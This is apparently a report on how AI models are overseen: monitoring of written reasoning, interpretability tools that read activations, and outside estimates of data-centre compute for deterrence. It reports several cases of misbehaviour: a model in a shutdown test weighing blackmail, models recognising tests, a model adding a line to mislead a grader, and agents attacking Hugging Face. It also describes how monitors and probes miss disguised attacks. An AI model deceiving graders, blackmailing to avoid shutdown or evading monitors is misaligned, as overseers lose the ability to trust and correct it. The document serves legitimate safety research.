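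If the cause is a training method or a design choice, OpenAI may be able to reverse it in the next model. If the cause is capability alone, every company's models will probably become harder to monitor as they improve, with the fastest change during a takeoff. OpenAI was still investigating the cause when it released Astra. Outsiders can't easily run the experiment because OpenAI has no plans to offer the version of Astra that answers without reasoning.

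### Who can read the reasoning

OpenAI's monitoring software reads the full reasoning in all of Astra's work with tools inside the company. What outside evaluators can read varies from one model to the next:

| Reader | Model | Access to the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| METR, study of January 2026 | GPT-5 | Full text |
| METR, same study | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Summaries |
| Apollo Research | GPT-6 Astra | Visible for two days of a three-day test |
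| Apollo Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| AISI | GPT-6 Astra | Raw text in some tests, and summaries through the customer interface |

These differences affect what evaluators can conclude. In METR's study, access to reasoning helped monitors much less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 than with GPT-5. METR suggested that the summaries might have left out useful details, but monitors also caught Claude very often without seeing its reasoning, so there was less room for improvement. Apollo wanted to know how often Astra wrote that it was being tested, but Apollo couldn't read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

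Unless a model is open-weight, the public usually sees only summaries of its reasoning, and AISI found these unreliable. In its long simulated cyberattacks with Astra, up to 80% of the summaries were missing. A customer who relied on them to supervise an agent could have had no account of its reasoning for most of the work.

A model's final answer is a poor substitute for its written reasoning. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested whether models' own values bias their answers. Monitors did much worse when they saw only the response meant for the user, where the models rarely disclosed the bias.

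Korbak and colleagues considered whether companies should show everyone the full text of a model's reasoning. Users could then spot and report problems, but companies might feel pressure to train the reasoning to look safe, because an ugly sentence could embarrass them or get them sued. That training could make the text less informative for everyone, so they made no recommendation. Giving the full text to a few evaluators under an agreement avoids most of this risk because the public doesn't see it.

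### The cost of keeping it readable

The main reason to keep a model's reasoning legible is that no other method can currently replace it. A model's actions often show that it did something harmful, but they are much less useful for telling a deliberate failure from an honest mistake. Researchers hope that reading a model's activations will eventually help with this, but in 2025 Korbak and colleagues thought these methods needed further breakthroughs before anyone could rely on them to oversee agents. They asked developers to agree on standard monitorability tests, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If a model became less monitorable during training, for example, a company could release an earlier version.

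OpenAI has followed much of this advice. It has published test results for models as far back as o3 and promises to include them in future system cards as long as monitoring reasoning remains an important part of its safety strategy. It released Astra despite the decrease, on the grounds that its other tests showed the model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety and security restrictions.

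Legible reasoning costs money. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that monitoring all the tool-using work customers do with Astra takes significant computing power. Longer reasoning is easier to monitor, so a company can recover some monitorability by having the model write more, but this makes each answer slower and more expensive. A company that refuses to use looped networks or other ways of reasoning without text may also fall behind competitors that use them.

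A promise never to train a model's reasoning directly might also reduce safety. Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, though far from clear, that such training could make models behave substantially better. A company that had made the promise would have to give up that benefit, even if the training would have made the model only slightly harder to monitor.

Competition makes it hard for one company to accept these drawbacks alone. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard. He argued that other companies might go further with less legible designs even if OpenAI didn't. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Pachocki as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". OpenAI says it will not let this ability decline past a certain limit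 unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The system card doesn't specify the limit, so outsiders can't tell how close Astra is to it.

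## What can be read from a model's internal activity?

When a model works something out without writing it down, it still does so in its activations, the numbers it computes internally. A developer can save all of these numbers, but they are unlabeled, so someone has to find out which patterns correspond to which ideas. Researchers made a good deal of progress on this in 2025 and 2026. Google has put simple checks on Gemini's activations to catch people who ask for help with cyberattacks, and Anthropic looks for signs of concealment in its models' activations before releasing the models. Outsiders can rarely do either, because they don't have the activations.

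### How to find a meaning in a list of numbers

For each token, a Transformer keeps a running list of thousands of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Let h be this list after some chosen layer. Many ideas correspond, at least roughly, to a direction in the space of all such lists, so that h lies further along one direction when the text is about hacking and further along another when it is in French. A linear probe uses h to estimate the probability p that a particular idea is present:

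p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and w·h is the sum of each number multiplied by its weight. The offset b shifts this sum, and σ, the same function as in METR's time-horizon curve, converts the result to a probability.

Suppose that h has only two numbers, w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A text with h = (1.5, 0.5) gets a total of 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so p is 82%. A text with h = (0.5, 1) gets a total of −1, so p is 27%.

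To learn w and b, researchers start with arbitrary values and a set of texts that people have labelled, with y = 1 if the idea is present and y = 0 if it isn't. The computer then changes the values in proportion to the probe's error, with a step size η:

w → w + η(y − p)h

b → b + η(y − p)

If the second text was about hacking, the error y − p is 0.73. With η = 1, the new weights are (2.37, −0.27) and the new offset is −0.27, which raises the text's probability from 27% to 66%. After many updates over thousands of texts, the weights converge to the direction that best separates the two groups.

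### Probes on Gemini's traffic

A probe takes almost no extra computation to run because the model has already computed h. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes for requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The simplest kind averages w·h over all the tokens in a request, which fails when the harmful part is short and the request is long. If 100 tokens in a 900,000-token prompt score 10 each and the rest score 0, the average is about 0.001. The probe the researchers selected for further tests instead scores every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest score.

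The table compares both probes with a separate copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash that reads each request and judges it.

| | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless requests wrongly flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short questions about security | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Very long coding requests | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
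| Short requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long requests | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn harmful gradually | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Requests that an AI disguised in a story | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model and does about as well on several tests, but it misses twice as many of the disguised attacks. At its 0.7% false-alarm rate, it would wrongly flag 7,000 of every million ordinary requests. Kramár and colleagues therefore let the probe decide the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had lower error than either method alone, though the uncertainty in this result was large.

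Keeping the highest score makes false alarms more likely on longer texts, and one variant flagged 82% of the very long harmless requests. Researchers can also train an ordinary probe on long texts, but this makes training 22 times as expensive. All of these error rates come from test sets designed to differ from the training data, so the rates on live traffic may be higher or lower.

Google could train these probes because security experts can read a request and say whether it is an attack. Researchers can't label a model's activations as deceptive in the same way, because they don't know for certain when a model is being deceptive. They can train a model to deceive and use its activations instead, but a probe that works on that model may fail on one that learned to deceive by itself.

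### Finding ideas that nobody has labelled

A sparse dictionary does not need labels. It approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large collection:

h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ

Each dᵢ is a direction, called a feature, and fᵢ is the strength with which it is active. The collection usually has many more directions than h has numbers, so there are endless ways to write the same h as a sum. Researchers get a useful answer by penalising sums that use many features. In a simple version, the computer minimises

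‖h − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and λ sets the penalty for each feature used. Suppose h = (3, 0.4) and the dictionary has one feature along each axis. Using both features gives no error and a penalty of 2λ. Using only the larger one gives an error of 0.4² = 0.16 and a penalty of λ. Keeping both gives the lower total if λ is 0.1, but dropping the smaller one does if λ is 0.5. A high λ makes the result easier to read but leaves more of the activation unexplained.

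A computer finds the directions by running this kind of optimisation on a very large number of activations, usually with a small neural network called a sparse autoencoder. People or AI models then look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and give the feature a name such as "security bypass". These names are guesses. A feature that is active in stories about liars might represent lying or a style of fiction.

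### Does the model use what a probe finds?

A model can also encode something that has no effect on its output. For example, its activations might reveal that a user is a nurse, even though the model would give anyone the same answer. A probe would detect the profession correctly, but it would be wrong to conclude that the profession had influenced the answer.

To test for influence, researchers change the activation h and see whether the output changes. They can add a multiple of a direction to h (steering), remove the direction from h (ablation) or swap one direction for another. They should also make a change of the same size in a random direction, because any large change can alter what a model writes.

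These tests don't always succeed. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) examined probes for hallucinations, in which a model states something false. Steering did not correct the errors in any of the seven models. In every model with more than 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its own output detected hallucinations about as well as the probes did, or better. Outsiders can measure that confidence without access to activations if the company provides the output probabilities.

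An attribution graph shows which features contributed to a particular output. Its links come from an estimate of how much the output would change if a feature were slightly stronger. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude Haiku 3.5 plans ahead when it writes a rhyming couplet. At the end of the first line, its activations already represented possible rhymes for the second, such as "rabbit".

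In a 2026 case, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, an error that an outsider could easily have mistaken for a lie. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the attribution graph contained a feature for "ends in 91" that was active before the model used the calculator and outweighed the calculator's result. The model had therefore worked out the answer in advance. They found signs that it registered the discrepancy as it wrote the answer, but none that it had planned to deceive anyone.

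### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a cheaper way to read activations, the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculated how a small change to h would affect what the model writes now or later, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. This gives a matrix J, and the lens then produces a probability for every word (strictly, every token) that the model knows:

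word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J h))

W is the model's own matrix for turning its final activations into words, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax converts them to probabilities. The highest-ranked words are those that h, on average, makes the model more likely to say at some point, not necessarily next. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied out a sentence about a painting and silently worked out 3² − 2, as instructed, the lens produced "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one.

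The lens passed several causal tests. When the model had picked soccer as its answer to "think of a sport", the researchers swapped the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, and the model said rugby. They also split the activation pattern for each concept into a part that a few of the lens's words could express and a remainder. The first part made up only 6–7% of the pattern's variance, but swapping it moved the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally large change to the remainder.

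This result is a reason for caution about any method that researchers judge by how much of an activation it reproduces. A dictionary could reproduce 93% of an activation and still miss the part that controls what the model says. The lens also leaves out most of the activation, and some of what it leaves out might matter for behaviour other than speech.

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to a test in which Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the lens's top words included "leverage", "blackmail", "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for words like "fake", it attempted blackmail in 13 runs, and the share of runs in which it wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model had therefore behaved well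 partly because it recognised the test. It still declined to blackmail in 93% of the altered runs, mostly on ethical grounds.

The lens also picked up a hidden goal that Anthropic had deliberately trained into a model. The words "reward" and "bias", which described the goal, appeared near the top of the list even when the model was answering an unrelated question such as 17 times 23, but they never appeared for a version without the goal.

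However, Gurnee and colleagues don't claim monitoring with the lens would be enough. A model can perform well-practised tasks without the representations the lens detects, and it might learn to misbehave in the same automatic way. The lens also works poorly for ideas that need more than one token, and it outputs a list of words without showing how they relate. "Blackmail" on the list could mean the model is considering it, or only that it has recognised the opportunity.

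### Turning activations into sentences

A natural language autoencoder gives more detail. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure as

share of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

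The share was 0.3–0.4 after initial training on summaries written by Claude and rose to 0.6–0.8 by the end. Text can score well without being true or even readable, so the researchers had to check both separately.

In one check, researchers gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for an odd one. It usually answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the text produced from its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in that text, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. This made it give odd numbers more often than steering in a random direction did. The result is fairly good evidence that the text described something the model was using, though small changes easily altered the model's behaviour on this prompt.

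The method also helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The text repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then searched the training data and found English translations of foreign questions paired with untranslated answers.

The main weakness is that the text often contains false details. For example, it might correctly identify a passage as Korean history but name a source that the passage doesn't mention. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more reliable. But the researchers could establish this only for claims about the input, which anyone can check. They had no way to check claims about the model's reasoning, which are the ones an auditor cares about.

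An activation oracle answers questions about an activation, such as whether the model believes it is in a test. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues trained one on a wide range of questions so that it would also work on new ones. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that a correct answer may prove little, since the oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that. According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), an oracle may also be unable to put a concept into words even when it is present in the activation. A "no" from an oracle is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't hiding anything.

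### What Anthropic found in its own models

Anthropic has used several of these methods in its safety assessments. For Opus 4.6, it tried activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse-dictionary features as practical tools. It also suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. According to the passage thezvi quotes, this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic adds that suspecting a test might be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the suspicion would also help it recognise misuse in real use. Thezvi comments that this shouldn't be hard to test.

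Anthropic found features for concealment and strategic manipulation, among others, in earlier versions of Mythos Preview, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. In one training task, the model was told not to use macros (shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code). It used one anyway and added a line to its program claiming that it hadn't. Its written output didn't explain why, but the text generated from its activations described the line as a way to mislead a grader. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic says its analyses indicate that the model is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them.

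"Aware" is a strong word for this evidence. The analyses can show that a representation of wrongdoing was active during the act. They show less clearly whether that representation influenced the act, and whether the model was representing its own behaviour or only recognising a familiar kind of situation.

Anthropic has also measured how often models recognise tests without saying so. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this for Claude on 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. In the paper on the method, 10 of 16 tests had rates above 5%, and in 7 of these the model never mentioned a test.

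The exact percentages mean less than the comparison. A transcript counted if the text for any of 50 randomly chosen tokens mentioned a test. If each text had a 0.1% chance of mentioning one by mistake, independently of the others, the share of transcripts wrongly counted would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 4.9%

With 500 tokens, it would be 39%. Sampling can also miss real cases. On the blackmail test, this method found awareness less often than the model openly expressed it, apparently because few of the 50 sampled tokens fell in the relevant part of a long response. The researchers recommend using the measure only to compare tests or conditions.

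### Why outsiders can do less

The methods differ a good deal in the access they require.

| Method | What it requires | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations and labelled examples | One probability |
| Sparse dictionary | A very large set of activations | Active features, which someone still has to name |
| Jacobian lens | The ability to trace effects backwards through the model | A ranked list of words |
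| Attribution graph | A dictionary and the ability to trace effects backwards | A diagram of one computation |
| Activation oracle | A copy of the model to train | Answers to questions |
| Natural language autoencoder | Two copies of the model to train | A few paragraphs |

Anyone can do all of this with an open-weight model. Anthropic has released its training code and autoencoders for several open models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* sets out to reproduce a small example of the Jacobian lens on an open model. The main stage of autoencoder training for the open model Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 graphics processors, which a university could afford. These studies can show whether a method works but not what a closed model is representing.

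Each new model also needs new tools, because training assigns meanings to directions from scratch, so weights that detect hacking in one model are useless in another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their autoencoders carried over fairly well to different versions of the same base model, but they didn't study this carefully. The choice of layer matters too. In a model with a planted goal, an autoencoder near the middle layer picked up the goal, but another, two-thirds of the way through, picked up only some of the resulting habits. If a developer releases models faster, outsiders have less time to find out which layer to read.

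Long agent transcripts are also hard to cover with an autoencoder, which writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce five million tokens of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider 10,000 tokens roughly the longest transcript for which this is practical, and real agents often write far more. Probes and the Jacobian lens require little enough compute to run on the whole transcript, and could identify the parts worth examining more closely.

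A perfect reading of one agent's activations might have shown how it understood a message on the board, but not who started the plan to attack Hugging Face or how the plan spread among 700 agents. For that, investigators need the messages and their order. They also need a way to recover the activations afterwards, because companies are unlikely to store thousands of numbers for every token. A developer that keeps the weights can recompute the activations by feeding a saved transcript back into the model. The gaps in OpenAI's transcripts would have limited this method, but it might have helped METR check what GPT-5.6 Sol said about the other agents' intentions.

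### Should auditors get access to the inside of a model?

An auditor who can only talk to a model has to rely on what it writes, and a model that recognises tests may write what the auditor hopes to read. Access to the activations provides a second kind of evidence. It also lets outsiders check the developer's claims, such as whether a feature named "concealment" represents concealment. At present, Anthropic trains the model, builds the tools, names the features and often uses other versions of Claude to grade the results. Mistakes shared across these steps could easily go unnoticed.

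An experiment by Anthropic suggests how much this access helps. AI auditors tried to find the hidden motive of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned about biases in the systems that score AI responses and secretly exploited them. Auditors with a natural language autoencoder found the motive in 12–15% of attempts. Auditors without one found it in less than 3%, even with other tools for reading activations. Ten independent attempts at the higher rate would have a 72–80% chance of at least one success, but someone would still have to recognise a correct report among the ten.

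In the same experiment, auditors who could search the texts from which the model had learned about the biases did well without reading any activations. An auditor with limited time might learn more from the training data than from the model's internals. But the auditor would need to know which texts to search, and a real hidden motive may not come from any identifiable set of documents.

Developers object that wider access makes theft more likely. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without safeguards indefinitely, because the developer can't revoke them as it could a stolen password. Every additional person or computer with access gives a thief another way in. The internals could also reveal design choices that competitors would like to copy. These are good reasons not to send a frontier model's weights to an auditor's office.

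These reasons are weaker grounds for refusing auditors who work on the developer's own computers. The auditor could submit a transcript and receive only word lists, probabilities or short explanations. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fill a terabyte, whereas a list of 25 words takes up less than a kilobyte. The developer can cap the data leaving its network at a level that allows millions of such lists but makes it impractical to smuggle out the weights.

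The auditor would then depend on the developer's tools, and a developer could choose a layer or dictionary that reveals little. To guard against this, auditors could bring their own code and let the developer inspect it before it runs. They could also ask the developer to plant an undisclosed flaw in a copy of the model. If the tools can't find that flaw, their failure to find one in the real model is only weak evidence that it has none.

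## What can be detected without a company's help?

Only a developer can give outsiders access to a closed model's activations. Rival governments, independent researchers and journalists usually have to rely on things a company can't easily hide, such as its buildings, purchases and products. Outsiders can use these to estimate well how much computing power a company has, but can learn little from them about how the company uses it.

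| Signal | What it reveals | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and trade data | How much hardware exists and who bought it | A few months for legal sales, a year or more for smuggling |
| Satellite images | The size of a data centre and whether it is running | None for construction, which starts up to two years before the chips run |
| Power and cooling permits | Planned capacity | None, if the local authority publishes them |
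| Company accounts | Total spending on computing | One to three months, and private companies may publish nothing |
| Hiring | Priorities and headcount | Weeks to months |
| Research papers | New methods | Months to years, if the company publishes at all |
| Products | What released models can do | Six weeks to more than a year after staff first use the model |

Of these, only products let outsiders test a model for themselves. Hiring will probably become less informative as agents take over more of the research, because a company can then expand its research without recruiting anyone.

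Company accounts can be useful when they are published. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch published this estimate seven weeks after the quarter ended. Evidence from trade data can take much longer to appear. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but Epoch's analysis came out only in September 2026.

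Outsiders can also check one signal against another. After a transcript of remarks by DeepSeek's founder leaked, Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* compared his claims about Huawei's hardware with technical papers and supply-chain data.

### From a photograph to a number of chips

Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI data centres. Its *Methodology* explains that staff find many of them through news reports and then look in satellite images for cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation. Free, low-resolution images are enough to show when land was cleared. Epoch buys images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less to count the fans on a cooling unit.

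The fans matter because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch estimates the power available to the computing equipment (IT power) as

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from other equipment, such as lighting. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly what a permit document implied.

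The next step is to divide the power by what each chip needs. Suppose that a building has 122 MW of IT power and that its chips draw 700 watts each. Other equipment raises this by a factor of 1.74, which is the figure Epoch uses for servers not made by Nvidia. The building then holds

122,000,000 / (700 × 1.74) ≈ 100,000 chips

Images can also show when a building starts operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks a site in Inner Mongolia, China, where coloured streaks on the cooling fans showed that they were turning. Epoch judged from these streaks that one building was running by June 2025 and two more by August 2026. In March 2026, it had seen water vapour above the first building but none above the second, which still had a crane over it.

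Epoch AI now covers 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. The largest by power is Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 MW. Elon Musk's Colossus 2 has less power, at 946 MW, but more computing capacity, equal to about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Horinger has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, or 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

These figures have large errors. Epoch thinks 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for New Carlisle would mean between about 740 and 1,450 megawatts. It once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site because it mistook one type of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch expected New Carlisle to be the first site to reach a gigawatt, while a competing model from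 the analysis firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

Epoch estimated on December 3, 2026, that its database covered only 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. A state looking for a rival's secret project would care most about the missing capacity, and smaller sites are the easiest to overlook.

### From chips to training compute

Researchers measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations, called training compute:

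training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. Chips lose time waiting for data or for each other, so it is well below 100%. With 100,000 chips, a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, 40% utilisation and 100 days of 86,400 seconds each, the result is

10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations

An outsider rarely knows any of these numbers exactly. If the number of chips could be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, utilisation could be between 30% and 50%, and the run could have lasted between 60 and 120 days, the estimate of training compute could be anywhere from 1.1 × 10²⁶ to 7.3 × 10²⁶ operations.

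A second method starts from the model. For each token in the training data, a Transformer needs about six operations per weight that it uses, so

training compute ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

Training a model that uses a trillion weights per token on 58 trillion tokens takes about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Outside observers can count the weights of an open-weight model, but they still need the developer to say how many tokens it was trained on. For a closed model, they usually know neither number.

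Outside researchers know more about data centers than about the training runs inside them. Epoch AI says its counts of large models include only those that companies have announced and whose training compute it can estimate. The first model in its data trained with more than 10²⁶ operations was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. There appear to be no reliable public estimates of training compute for the closed flagship models of 2026, including Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra.

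The formula can still rule some training runs out. A company with 1,000 such chips would need more than 27 years to complete the run in the example. But the formula rules out less than people might expect, because even Horinger, a site that is tiny next to Colossus 2, could train a model on the scale of Grok-3. Epoch puts Horinger's peak speed at 1.6 × 10²⁰ eight-bit operations a second. At 40% utilisation the site could perform 10²⁶ operations in 18 days, or in about 36 if the chips had to train with more precise numbers at half the speed. This assumes that all its buildings can work on one model and that nobody else is using them.

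### What the building doesn't show

A data centre's roof looks much the same whether the site is training a model, serving customers or running research agents. Epoch often doesn't know who is using a site, let alone for what, because AI companies rent computing power under agreements that are often secret. As with the two research projects that grew at equal rates, outsiders who know the total computing power still can't tell how it is divided among uses.

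If a company raises the share of a large site used for research agents from 10% to 40%, it quadruples its automated workforce without buying any chips. During a takeoff, this is probably the change that outsiders would most want to detect.

National totals are even less informative about a particular company. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI. Disclosure by the companies would help, but OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has published its capacity over time, measured in electrical power. According to Epoch AI, that capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Even these figures don't show how OpenAI divided the power between research and customers.

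The final training run is a small part of the research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs for released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research, so an outsider who estimated every final run correctly would still have missed about 90% of the spending. Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, have since disclosed their research computing costs to sell shares to the public, but most developers do not publish theirs.

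Better algorithms leave no physical trace, and the relationship between compute and capability has changed before. Each new GPT model used to take roughly 100 times as much training compute as the last. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 broke this pattern, which would have required about 10²⁷ operations.

Counting operations can even give the wrong growth rate for hardware. Epoch found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Running agents depends heavily on memory and on the connections between chips, and both had improved.

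Anthropic's acceleration is the best real test of these signals so far, and they probably would not have revealed it. METR was confident that training compute had not caused the acceleration, so an analyst with a perfect count of Anthropic's chips would have had little reason to suspect it.

### Could states deter each other from a takeoff?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that rival states will deter each other from racing to build superintelligence, which it defines as AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. Because the first state to build it might dominate all the others, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, perhaps starting with cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, using missiles. Knowing this, no state would try. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured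 destruction of the Cold War.

Under MAIM, a state has to notice a threatening research project before it succeeds and tell it apart from all the projects that aren't a threat, whereas a nuclear power had to notice missiles already in the air and retaliate.

The political scientist Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that states can reliably monitor one another's AI progress. He first objects that chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, because new algorithms, architectures or ways of using data can matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost far less to develop than comparable American ones. R1 surprised senior US officials, even though US intelligence had been watching Chinese AI for years.

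Arnold also argues that a breakthrough could come too quickly for a rival to detect and act on it. Observers would have to follow many laboratories, some with several sites. Monitoring could also make things worse, because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its methods too. States would respond with more secrecy and perhaps disinformation about how far behind they were.

A simple calculation shows why poor observation is dangerous. Suppose that a state puts the chance that its rival is close to superintelligence at q. If the rival is close, waiting will cost the state D. An attack costs A and always works. Attacking then has the lower expected cost if

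q > A / D

If losing the race would be 25 times as bad as an attack, the state should attack whenever q is above 4%. Suppose q starts at 1%, and satellites then spot a huge delivery of chips, which is five times as likely if the rival is making a bid for superintelligence as if it isn't. q rises to 4.8%, so the state attacks, even though there is a 95% chance that the chips were for something else, such as the national cloud service in Arnold's example. Real governments don't decide by formula, and an attack might fail or start a war, which raises A. But the worse a state fears losing would be, the weaker the evidence on which it might act.

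*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states learn to distinguish "destabilizing AI projects" from acceptable use, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services. It predicts that AI-assisted verification will help once development needs less centralisation or computing power. Its strategy also depends on espionage and cyber sabotage being relatively easy. Arnold replies that the verification tools don't exist yet and may arrive too late, and he doubts that governments would distinguish between projects accurately and in time.

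Spies could learn about a company's algorithms and how it uses its chips, which no satellite can show. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023, and a foreign intelligence service could presumably do better. But Arnold thinks China can spy on American laboratories more easily than the United States can spy on Chinese ones, and deterrence requires each side to see what the other is doing. A spy who reads a company's messages also learns only what its staff know. In mid-July 2026, a spy inside OpenAI would not have learned that the company's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI didn't know.

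Arnold's worry about speed looks less urgent after 2026, at least for now. METR found an acceleration that developed over many months, which would have given a rival time to react. However, METR could estimate it only roughly, even with Anthropic's cooperation, and a spy agency with a few stolen documents would probably be less certain. Deterrence doesn't require certainty, since a government planning a secret project can't be sure it will stay secret. But under MAIM, states would risk a war based on their reading of evidence that has so far been hard to interpret.

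### What states could check if they cooperated

Many people who work on frontier AI think better tools are needed to manage the pace of progress. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which claims that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the 1,134 employees who had signed at publication included chief executives and chief scientists. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the letter asks for preparation for future coordination, not a slowdown now.

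Satellite images could be one of the tools outside observers use to track AI data centres, but analysts would need better shared methods. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that SemiAnalysis sells its model privately and that Epoch doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images. Four other methods could show more, but they need some cooperation from the companies or states that own the chips.

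**Chip registries** are the closest to being ready. Manufacturers would report each advanced chip they sold, owners would report transfers, and inspectors would check serial numbers at data centres. Timing a chip's reply to a coded message from a nearby computer could also show roughly where it is. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Delaying the reply would only make the chip seem farther away. The main difficulty is chips already in use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's supply at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A registry that started with that much uncertainty could miss many chips, and it wouldn't show what the registered ones were used for.

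**Workload classification** tries to tell whether chips are training a model or serving customers from their power use, memory traffic and other activity. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate and exchange results in step for weeks. When chips serve customers, their activity follows demand. Software can probably tell these apart if the operator is honest, but an operator could disguise a training run by adding pointless work. Modern training is also harder to recognise, because the model learns partly by writing large numbers of answers, which looks like serving customers. Running research agents looks even more like it. The method isn't ready for use between rivals.

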